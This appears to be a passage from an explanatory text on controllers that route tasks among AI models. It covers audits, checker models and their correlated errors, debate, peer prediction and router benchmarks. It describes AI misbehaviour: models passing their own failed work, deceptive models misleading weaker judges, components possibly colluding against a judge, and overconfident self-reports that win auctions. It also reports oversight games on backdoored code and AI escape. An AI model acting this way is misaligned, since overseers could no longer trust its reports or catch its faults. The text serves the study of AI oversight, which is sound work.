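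A controller doesn't need to build convincing tests if it audits real work after the component has finished it. If it waits until then to pick tasks at random, no clue in a task can reveal whether it will be checked. The controller can also compare these results with those from announced audits on similar tasks. If a component passes 95% of announced audits but only 80% of unannounced ones, about 75 of each are enough for a good chance of detecting the difference. Because these checks come after delivery, they suit work that the owner can still undo, but a change to a live database needs a check before it takes effect.

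## Using other models as checkers

An audit needs a result that someone can grade. A controller often lacks one, for example when a component writes a legal summary or plans a new program, so it may use another model to judge the work. This is a form of scalable oversight, which means judging work that the judge could not easily do or check alone. Much of the research is about how a weaker system can supervise a stronger one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several proposed methods, including debates between models and having a model criticise its own work.

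A second model is useful if it catches mistakes that the first one missed. It doesn't have to be better at the task, but it does have to make different mistakes. A controller can choose among four kinds of check, listed here from the least to the most independent of the component:

1. The same model reviews the work again.
2. A model from a different family, usually from another developer, reviews it.
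3. A program computes a confidence figure from evidence recorded during the work.
4. A program runs the work, or checks a formal proof that it is correct.

### Asking the same model again

The bug-finding review that Kaddour and colleagues tested was a check of the first kind. It made estimates less overconfident but did not clearly improve discrimination, possibly because a model tends to overlook the kinds of error it makes.

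Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this tendency using requirements that a program could verify, such as unit tests for code. They compared how often each of 12 models wrongly passed its own failed work with how often it wrongly passed that of unrelated models. On coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts right, so an owner who looked only at average accuracy would have missed the problem. On simpler instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two of the 12 models showed a statistically significant preference for their own work.

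Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most apparent self-preference comes from uncertainty on hard questions. A model that got a question wrong probably found it hard, so it will also be unsure when it judges other answers to that question. They tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. This uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments, and half of the earlier results lost their statistical significance. Whatever the cause, a model is a poor checker for a controller to use on tasks the model is likely to get wrong.

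A model from a different family is often a better checker than the model that produced the answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. As models became stronger, they became less useful for checking their own work and more useful for checking the work of models from other families.

### When checkers make the same mistakes

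Suppose two checkers each judge 100 patches and get 80 right. The controller accepts their verdict when they agree and asks a person when they disagree. The benefit of the second checker depends on how many of their 20 mistakes fall on the same patches:

| Mistakes in common | Both right | Disagree | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (independent errors) | 64 | 32 | 94% |
| 12 | 72 | 16 | 86% |
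| 16 | 76 | 8 | 83% |

If two checkers each make 20 mistakes on the same 100 answers and their errors are independent, the second catches 16 of the first one's mistakes. If they share 16 mistakes, it catches only 4. The controller then runs two checks, but when the checkers agree, they are right only 83% of the time, compared with 80% for one checker alone.

A weaker checker can therefore be a better choice. One that gets 70 patches right, but whose errors are independent of the first checker's, catches 14 of the first checker's 20 mistakes. When the two agree, they are right 90% of the time, but they disagree on 38 patches, which creates more work for the person.

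Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of exam questions with four options, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when from different companies. When one model graded the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked an answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

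Newer tests show the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Using models from different developers hardly helped. The correlation between errors (0 if independent, 1 if identical) averaged 0.42 for strong models from different developers and 0.40 for models within Google's Gemini family. On product data from online shops, however, *SynthAVE*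 (2026) found a correlation of 0.34 between families and 0.53 within them. A controller's owner should therefore measure how much a checker from a different family helps on the controller's own tasks.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and had an average error correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 1 / 0.39 = 2.6 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy. The best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel on all three sets of questions. People also disagree on many of these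 questions, so some of the shared errors may reflect real ambiguity.

A panel can still outperform each of its judges, as it did in *SynthAVE*, where 21 judges built from several models and prompts were worth only 2.6 votes. But adding less similar judges does not always improve a vote. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open-weight models to six strong ones, the panel's effective votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three strong models from different developers did better on their own, at 93.3%.

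### Confidence computed outside the model

A controller can also estimate confidence without asking any model for an overall opinion. Knafou, Mottin and colleagues (2026), in *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task*, describe a system that answers questions about films this way:

1. A model searches a collection of articles and records claims, each with a quotation from the passage that supports it.
2. The controller uses two small language models to check whether the quotation supports the claim.
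3. It accepts an answer only if supported claims from two passages, or very strong support from one, stand behind it.
4. It computes the confidence from the passages that contain supported claims.

The model can't submit a confidence figure, so it can't raise its score by reporting high confidence. It can still influence the score through which evidence it records, and a passage can support a claim that doesn't answer the question.

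The system answered 59 of 64 questions correctly, placing sixth among 25 entries in a competition. Its confidence figures ranked 13th on a measure that rewards high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. With only five wrong answers, that measure depended heavily on a few questions. Knafou and colleagues later wrote simple rules that used the same records and raised the confidence score from 0.49 to 0.70. They wrote the rules after studying the system's errors, so the improvement might be smaller on new questions.

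Running code or checking a proof is even more independent, because the result does not depend on any model's judgement. But these checks cover only what someone has specified, which is why two valid proofs in the trial on open conjectures did not count as successes. Similarly, code can pass all its tests and still contain a deliberate flaw.

### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. Each debater is meant to expose flaws that the judge would not find alone. A controller could have one model argue that a patch is correct and another that it is faulty.

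The debaters' confidence is a poor guide to who is winning. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates on policy questions between pairs of models and, after every speech, privately asked each model to estimate its chance of winning. The two estimates should add up to 100% and so average 50%, but they averaged 73% after the opening speeches and 83% after the final ones. In 62% of the debates, both sides ended above 75%. Even when models debated copies of themselves and knew that their chance was exactly 50%, their average confidence rose from 50% to 57%.

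These were older models, and the policy questions had no agreed right answer. But Pitre and colleagues also saw confidence rise in debates about questions with right answers, more so when the group ended up wrong. The controller therefore has to rely on the judge.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied how well a weaker model can check a stronger one. Models played four games in which an overseer tried to stop an opponent from misleading or escaping it. The researchers measured general ability on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess on which a 400-point advantage normally means winning about 10 games in 11. They estimated the overseer's chance of success against an opponent rated 400 points higher. The estimates account for a chain of oversight, in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one.

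| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a deliberate flaw in code that passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate has the best result in the table, but a judge would be right 50% of the time by guessing. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better on most of the question sets, and stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. A controller that uses debate should therefore use its strongest trusted model as the judge.

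The estimates are rough because they come from lines fitted to the results. In the backdoor games the models actually played, even the strongest attackers barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers. The opponents also had instructions to defeat the overseer, and a component's honest mistakes should be easier to catch. But Engels and colleagues assumed that the debaters would oppose each other, and two components that gain from the same verdict might cooperate to deceive the judge.

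A judge can also rank competing answers without a debate. In *ALIGN*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reward each agent according to its rank and its confidence in its answer. They prove that competing agents can do at least as well as a single agent with the same total number of candidate answers, even if the answers are correlated. The proof assumes that agents don't tend to prefer answers that the judge considers worse, which may be false if an agent's operator is trying to sell something.

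### Peer prediction

Peer prediction rewards an answer for how well it helps to predict other participants' answers, so it needs neither a known right answer nor a judge that can recognise one. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another's. The participant whose answer the expert read gets:

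score = ln(probability after) − ln(probability before)

The score is 0.92 if reading the answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 50%, and −0.69 if it lowers the estimate from 20% to 10%. The reasoning is that someone who understands a problem can often help predict what others will say about it, including where they will go wrong.

If all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can gain by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium yields a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues prove that an approximate version of this result holds when beliefs differ, provided that the pool of participants and experts is large and varied.

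The expert can be much weaker than the participants. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. An expert with only 135 million parameters supplied the scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using ratings from a judge with 7 billion parameters. In other tests, ordinary judges did worse than guessing at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with a size gap of more than 100 times.

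The method depends on enough participants being honest. In one test with four participants, the deceptive ones scored higher than the honest ones when they made up at least half the group. A much smaller expert did better, and had trouble only when three of the four were deceptive.

Its accuracy also varied by subject. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. For single answers, the correlation with correctness was at most 0.19, and with a 7-billion-parameter expert it was −0.16. Common mistakes may contribute to the problem, since a component that repeats a widespread misconception can help the expert predict everyone else's answers.

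A controller must also run several components on the same task before it can compute a score. This makes peer prediction better for rating components over many tasks, as a supplement to their track records, than for choosing one for a new task.

### Combining reports and checks

A controller that has a component's self-report and several checkers' verdicts needs a way to combine them. The controller that Papamarkou and colleagues proposed in May 2026 does this with Bayes' rule, updating its estimate of the chance of success after each report or verdict. The rule is simplest with odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

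new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^α

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a source gives this report when the work is good than when it is bad. The controller estimates it from past results. The weight α is lower for sources that are unreliable or that tend to make the same mistakes as other sources.

Suppose a component solves 35% of bugs of a certain type, so the controller starts with odds of 0.35 / 0.65 = 0.54.

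The component reports 90% confidence. It has reported confidence this high on 80% of its successes and 60% of its failures, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33. With a weight of 1, the odds of success rise to 0.72, or a 42% chance.

Two checkers then approve the patch. Each approves 80% of good patches and 20% of bad ones, a ratio of 4. If their errors were independent, the combined ratio would be 4 × 4 = 16 and the chance of success would be 92%. If instead both checkers were wrong about the same 12% of good patches and the same 12% of bad ones, they would both approve 72% of good patches and 12% of bad ones. The combined ratio would then be only 6, and the chance of success 81%. Giving each checker a weight of 0.65 produces almost the same result, because 4^0.65 × 4^0.65 is about 6.

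The difference can change what the controller does next. Suppose a good patch is worth $10, a faulty one costs $30, and a full set of tests costs $4 and would reveal any fault. If the patch has a 92% chance of being good, the tests would save an average of 0.08 × $30 = $2.40, which is less than they cost, so the controller should skip them. At 81%, they would save about $5.65, so it should run them.

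A fixed weight is an approximation. If only one checker had reported, its verdict should have counted in full and raised the chance of success to 74%, but a weight of 0.65 would give 64%. The controller could instead learn a ratio for every combination of verdicts, but this would require many more past results. Papamarkou and colleagues list how to handle dependent evidence as an open problem. Their paper offers examples and design patterns but does not test a complete controller.

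Experiments with panels of judges suggest that allowing for dependence between judges improves the controller's estimate of its own confidence more than it improves the verdict. On eight fact-checking datasets, Hossain and colleagues found that two methods meant to account for errors the judges share were no more accurate than a simple majority vote. In Kohli's tests, established ways of weighting votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the right answers.

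An average correlation can also hide a shared bias. Hossain and colleagues changed the labels on some examples so that a group of judges with the same bias was wrong more often. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent even though its majority verdicts had become less reliable. Their methods for detecting such patterns needed about 100 examples with trusted answers, so an owner who relies on models as checkers still needs some of the work graded by other means.

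## Testing the whole controller against simpler alternatives

A controller can have calibrated reports, a sensible selection rule and independent checks, and still solve no more tasks than its best component alone. The owner can find out only by comparing the whole system with simpler designs that use the same components and the same budget, counting requests for reports as part of that budget.

### The baselines

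Suppose component P solves 80 of 100 test tasks and component Q solves 70, and at least one of them succeeds on 90. A controller that uses their self-reports solves 82. The table compares it with four alternatives:

| Alternative | How it chooses | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Tosses a coin for each task | 75 |
| Best single component | Always uses P | 80 |
| External router | Predicts from the task and past results | 83 |
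| Oracle | Knows in advance who will succeed | 90 |

The controller adds 2 tasks to P's total, while a perfect choice would add 10. Replacing the self-assessments with the external router would work slightly better.

The owner should use separate tasks to choose the best single component, because the component with the highest score on the test tasks was probably also lucky on them. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) recommend choosing it on one half of the data and comparing it with the controller on the other. Their main baseline is the best model for each type of task. This baseline is harder to beat than the best model overall, and an owner can look up the model for each type in a table.

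A controller may be unable to match the oracle's score, because some of that score can come from luck. If P and Q each had an independent 50% chance on every task, an oracle would solve 75%, but no forecast made before the work could raise a controller's average above 50%. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked for this kind of luck in *The Routing Plateau* by replacing each model's single result on one set of questions with the majority result of ten attempts. The oracle's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so most of its advantage did not come from luck.

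A controller can also look good just because it sends most tasks to the stronger component. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) controls for this with a task-blind baseline, which gives each component the same share of tasks as the controller does but ignores what the tasks are. If the controller above sends 60% of tasks to P and 40% to Q, the task-blind version solves 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 70 = 76. In a test of four open-source routers on four benchmarks, routing had no statistically clear advantage over this baseline on any benchmark.

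External routers often barely beat a single good model, or fail to. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routing methods on 21 datasets. With 20 small models to choose from, random choice averaged 48.8%, the best single model 68.0%, the best router 71.9%, and an oracle that always picks the best model for each question 91.6%, according to Shihab and colleagues' summary of the results. With stronger models, the best router improved on GPT-5 by 4%, but a commercial router with its own pool of models scored 24.7% below GPT-5.

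Lu and colleagues compared 21 routers on five benchmarks and found that the top five differed by an average of 0.22 percentage points. Even the best routers were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. Ten times more training data, larger models for reading the question and further fine-tuning together added only 1.24 points. Lu and colleagues suggest that routers need evidence beyond the question, such as the beginning of a model's answer. Self-reports could also provide this.

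### Bids based on stated confidence

Fradkin and Krishnan tested this in April 2026 with six models and 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of bug reports from open-source Python projects. Before starting work, each model estimated its chance of success and the number of tokens it would use. The outcomes came from separate runs in which the models could use a command line, run tests and revise their work.

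They then simulated auctions. In each one, a single model bid against a random reserve price between $0 and $1, the most that the customer would pay. The model got the task if its bid was below the reserve price. Fradkin and Krishnan calculated the bid from the model's own forecasts, as the payment for success at which it would expect to break even:

bid = (token cost + $2 × (1 − p)) / p

Here p is the stated chance of success and $2 is the penalty for failure.

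| Model | Solved | Average stated chance | Auctions won | Profit per task | Profit with perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.6% | 92.9% | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.6% | 76.5% | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.6% | 63.2% | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 79.6% | 66.3% | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 75.8% | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
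| GPT-5-mini | 75.3% | 61.4% | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |

The first three models solved the same share of tasks, but their win rates ranged from 5% to 85%. The bid formula explains most of this difference, even when token costs are ignored. Gemini's average report gives a bid of $2 × 0.071 / 0.929 = $0.15, and a random price between $0 and $1 exceeds that 85% of the time. The same calculation gives Opus a bid of $0.61 and a win rate of 39%. It gives GPT-5.2 a bid of $1.16, which can never win.

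The simulated figures for Opus and GPT-5.2 differ from these because the models' estimates varied from task to task. GPT-5.2 could win only when its estimated chance of success was above two thirds, which brought its bid below $1. Opus won less often than its average estimate implies, partly because its bids also had to cover token costs. An estimate below the average also raises a bid by more than an estimate equally far above the average lowers it.

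A model that always reported the true rate of 80.6% would have bid $0.48 and won 52% of its auctions. Gemini therefore won too many auctions and the other two won too few. Each auction had only one bidder, so Gemini's extra wins took no work from the others. If the three had competed on their average reports, Gemini would have won every task despite being no better at them.

Gemini also had the largest reported profit, but that figure is hard to reconcile with a $2 penalty for every failure, so it is weak evidence that overconfidence is profitable. If Gemini was as likely to win the tasks it would fail as those it would solve, it would have earned about $0.39 per task from successes and lost $0.33 on failures, leaving $0.06, which is less than Opus earned. The win rates are more reliable evidence because they depend only on the bids.

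The models also underestimated how many tokens they would use, typically forecasting about a fifth of the true number. *MarketBench* gives the median ratio of estimated to actual tokens as 0.02 in its main text and 0.19 in an appendix. The higher figure fits its results for individual models, which range from 0.03 for Gemini to 0.67 for GPT-5.2-pro. Krishnan and Fradkin's blog post, *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, also gives about 0.2 for all the models and 0.02 for Gemini alone.

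### Giving the models their own records

Fradkin and Krishnan next gave each model a short summary of its record on the other tasks before asking for a forecast. For example, they might tell Opus that it had solved 81.5% of 92 other tasks, had forecast an average 76.6% chance of success, and had typically used 2.4 times as many tokens as it had forecast. If there were enough tasks from the same software project, the summary also included the model's record on those.

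| | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated chance (79.0% solved) | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| ECE | 0.107 | 0.062 |
| Brier score | 0.184 | 0.169 |
| Estimated / actual tokens | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Average auction profit per task | $0.085 | $0.082 |

Calibration improved, but profit did not. Even the improved Brier score was slightly worse than the score a forecaster would get by always stating the average success rate. In their blog post, Krishnan and Fradkin explain that the record gave the models information about their general ability but too little about the task at hand. A controller that keeps such records could correct the models' reports itself.

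### A live trial on 50 tasks

Fradkin and Krishnan also built a working market for 50 of the tasks. Each of the six models stated its price and its chance of success, and the controller gave the task to the model with the highest score:

score = p × (value of the task − price) − (1 − p) × penalty − expected cost

The penalty rose with the model's stated chance of success and was 27% larger at 90% than at 60%. If the first attempt failed, a different model made a second attempt. The models had to submit a single patch per attempt and couldn't run tests while they worked.

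| Design | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Market | 29 of 50 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, also with two attempts | 24 of 50 |
| Market, second run | 23 of 50 |
| Central router | 27 of 50 |
| Market in which models saw their own records | 28 of 50 |

The market's first run beat GPT-5.2 by five tasks, but it also used a third more tokens and could give the second attempt to a different model. To separate the effect of bidding from that of having several models, Fradkin and Krishnan replaced the bidding with a central router, GPT-5.2-pro, which assigned the work after reading the tasks and information about the models, including their reputations. With the router, the models solved 27 tasks, compared with 23 in a new run of the market. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the market's lower score mainly to Gemini, which bid aggressively and won more tasks than its results justified.

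In the last version, each model had to start from its past success rate, subtract any past overconfidence, and raise the estimate only if the task looked easier than average. This market solved 28 tasks.

These differences are too small to rank the designs. The market solved 29 tasks in one run and 23 in another under nominally the same conditions, so chance alone can produce a gap larger than most of those in the table. The 95% confidence interval for a score of 29 out of 50 is 44% to 71%.

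Comparing results task by task gives a little more information. The market solved 11 tasks that GPT-5.2 failed, GPT-5.2 solved 6 that the market failed, and the two had the same result on the other 33. If the two designs were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. If the designs disagreed this often, a trial would need about 265 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of ten percentage points. The trial also did not test choosing at random among the six models with the same rule for second attempts, which would have shown how much the variety of models contributed on its own.

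Letting a model run tests and revise its work mattered more than how the model was chosen. Under those conditions, GPT-5.2 alone solved 37 of the same 50 tasks. An oracle choosing among all six models under the same conditions would have solved 42.

### Training models to answer or pass

*DiSRouter* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) reports much stronger evidence for self-assessment. Its system arranges five Qwen2.5 models in a cascade, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model either answers the question or replies "I don't know", which passes the question to the next larger model. The largest model has to answer.

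An instruction tells the models how much cost matters, represented by a number α: 0.2 when accuracy comes first, 0.5 for a balance and 0.8 when cost comes first. The training has two stages:

1. The model answers each training question several times. If its share of correct answers is below 1 − α, the researchers replace its response with "I don't know". They then fine-tune the model on these examples, with equal numbers of answers and passes.
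2. The model practises with reinforcement learning. It receives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and (1 − α)^0.5 for passing.

A model with probability p of being right expects a reward of p for answering, so it should answer only if:

p > (1 − α)^0.5

This gives thresholds of 89% when accuracy is the priority, 71% when accuracy and cost are balanced, and 45% when cost is the priority. The rule resembles Chow's, except that the component applies the threshold itself. The controller never receives a probability, so it can't recalibrate one. The reward for passing also doesn't depend on how likely the next model is to succeed on that question.

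Zheng and colleagues measured utility, which is accuracy minus α times cost, on seven datasets of mathematics, general knowledge and reading questions. They set model costs from 0.1 for the smallest model to 0.9 for the largest. Their table includes the smallest and largest models but not the best single model for each setting, so that row in the table below is calculated from their figures for individual models.

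| Method | Accuracy, balanced | Cost, balanced | Utility, accuracy first | Utility, balanced | Utility, cost first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Largest model | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Best single model | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| RouteLLM | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| FORC | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| FrugalGPT | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
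| GraphRouter | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Self-assessment, first stage only | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Self-assessment, both stages | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Oracle | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

RouteLLM, FORC, FrugalGPT and GraphRouter are existing methods that use a separately trained model to judge the question or the answer. The best of them, GraphRouter, hardly improved on the best single model, whereas trained self-assessment improved on it by 0.06 to 0.09 in all three settings. The cost figures count only the model that finally answers, and Zheng and colleagues treat the cost of passing as negligible.

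A more direct comparison tested how well different methods predicted whether the 7-billion-parameter model would get a question right, using equal numbers of questions it could and couldn't answer. The model's own decision to answer or pass was right 80% of the time. An external classifier built on Llama3-8B, a model of similar size, was right 71% of the time, and a much smaller classifier was right 56% of the time.

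The advantage was smaller on three unfamiliar datasets. In the balanced setting, self-assessment had a utility of 0.48, compared with 0.42 for the best external method. Using only the 1.5-billion-parameter model would have scored 0.45. However, an owner choosing a single model based on results from the familiar datasets would have picked the 3-billion-parameter one, which scored 0.42.

The cascade was easy to change. With only three of the five models and no retraining, its utility in the balanced setting fell only from 0.61 to 0.60. Each model in the cascade learns only about itself, whereas an external router usually has to learn about each new model.

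### Other comparisons with external prediction

Untrained self-reports have done less well in other tests. Shihab and colleagues ran eight small models from six families on every question and chose the most confident model's answer. They compared this with routers that used only the question to choose one model to run. The table shows the confidence figures after correction with temperature scaling.

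| Method | ARC-Challenge (science) | HellaSwag (common sense) | GSM8K (arithmetic) | MMLU (exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 64.7% | 45.7% | 38.5% | 44.7% |
| Best single model for the dataset | 87.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 60.7% |
| Most confident model | 87.7% | 67.3% | 58.5% | 60.7% |
| Best external router | 88.7% | 68.3% | 67.5% | 63.0% |
| Oracle | 97.0% | 93.7% | 86.0% | 91.3% |

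Although the controller had to run all eight models, choosing the most confident one for each question was only about as accurate as always using the best single model on three datasets, and much less accurate on arithmetic. An earlier pilot with four models shows how accuracy can fall. On arithmetic, choosing by confidence corrected the best model's mistakes on 10% of questions but replaced its right answers with wrong ones on 13%.

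Even the external router's small advantage is uncertain. Each dataset had only 200 to 300 questions, and after correcting for the number of methods compared, Shihab and colleagues could not rule out that the best router they tested was no better than the best single model. They also found that rounding confidence to four decimal places turned about a third of the values into exactly 1, which created ties, and lowered accuracy by up to three points.

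*Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different signals predict whether Llama-3.1-8B will answer correctly. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing. An external router that read the question scored 0.59 on familiar datasets and 0.55 on new ones. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity before it answered scored 0.69 on familiar datasets and 0.65 on new ones. The internal activity therefore contained useful information that the model's stated confidence did not convey.

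Token probabilities need no such classifier. In Nguyen's tests, they roughly matched or beat an external router, which stopped improving after about 250 to 500 labelled examples.

An external router can also use a much larger model to read the question. *LLM Router* (2026) uses the internal activity of one model to predict whether other, strong models will succeed. With Qwen3.5-122B as the reader, AUROC was 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4. This method requires no access to the internals of the models being chosen, so the weak results of the external classifiers in *DiSRouter* do not show that external prediction is always worse than self-assessment.

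A favourable comparison can also disappear when the owner adds a simple baseline. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b attempted mathematics problems either directly or with repeated self-correction. A controller that chose self-correction when the model's stated confidence was below 70% solved 78.0% of problems with 45,000 tokens per problem. It outperformed a router that asked the model to pick a method, which solved 73.8% with 71,300 tokens. Compared with always using self-correction, which solved 78.5% with 47,600 tokens, the controller saved about 5% of the tokens but solved slightly fewer problems.

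### Why the verdicts differ

Training is one likely reason the results differ. Fradkin and Krishnan used models as their developers released them, while Zheng and colleagues trained each model on 10,000 questions in each stage to recognise which questions it could answer. Self-REF, which trained its model to signal doubt, also outperformed untrained self-reports. Agora and SALE got good results without such training, but Agora corrected the reports and SALE had other agents judge the bids.

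What an agent learns from training may depend on the task. Hathidara trained an agent in a simulated household, rewarding it for confidence that matched its eventual success. The agent got better at predicting which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. This is enough for a controller that chooses a component before the work begins, if different components fail on different tasks. If they all fail on the same tasks, the controller can use their self-assessments to recognize a hard task, but not to choose a component for it.

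The tasks also differed. A model judging whether it can answer a short exam question can work out much of the answer as it judges, and it then answers under the same conditions. Whether a bug fix succeeds depends on hidden tests and on the tools available. GPT-5.2 solved as few as 24 and as many as 37 of the same 50 tasks depending on its working conditions, so no single forecast could have been right for both results. *MarketBench* asked the model to forecast success "in one attempt", but let it test and revise its work in the runs that decided the outcome.

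The choice of components made self-assessment more useful in DiSRouter than in MarketBench. DiSRouter's five models came from one family, with accuracies from 38% to 85% and very different costs. Each model only had to decide whether to pass a question to a larger one, which was usually a good choice when it was unsure. In the balanced setting, an oracle's utility was 0.26 higher than the best single model's, so there was a lot to gain from choosing well. The six models in MarketBench solved between 75% and 81% of tasks, and an oracle would have solved only five more of the 50 tasks than GPT-5.2 did. MarketBench's controller also had to compare reports from models made by three developers. This requires the reports to share a common scale, which a cascade with a separate threshold for each model doesn't need.

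An owner can test these explanations by changing one thing at a time. For example, the owner could run trained and untrained versions of the same models on the same tasks, first in a pool from one family and then in a mixed pool, and compare each run with the best single component and an external router. If training helps only in the single-family pool, the models have probably learned when to pass a task to a stronger model, but their reports are still not comparable enough to choose between equally strong models.
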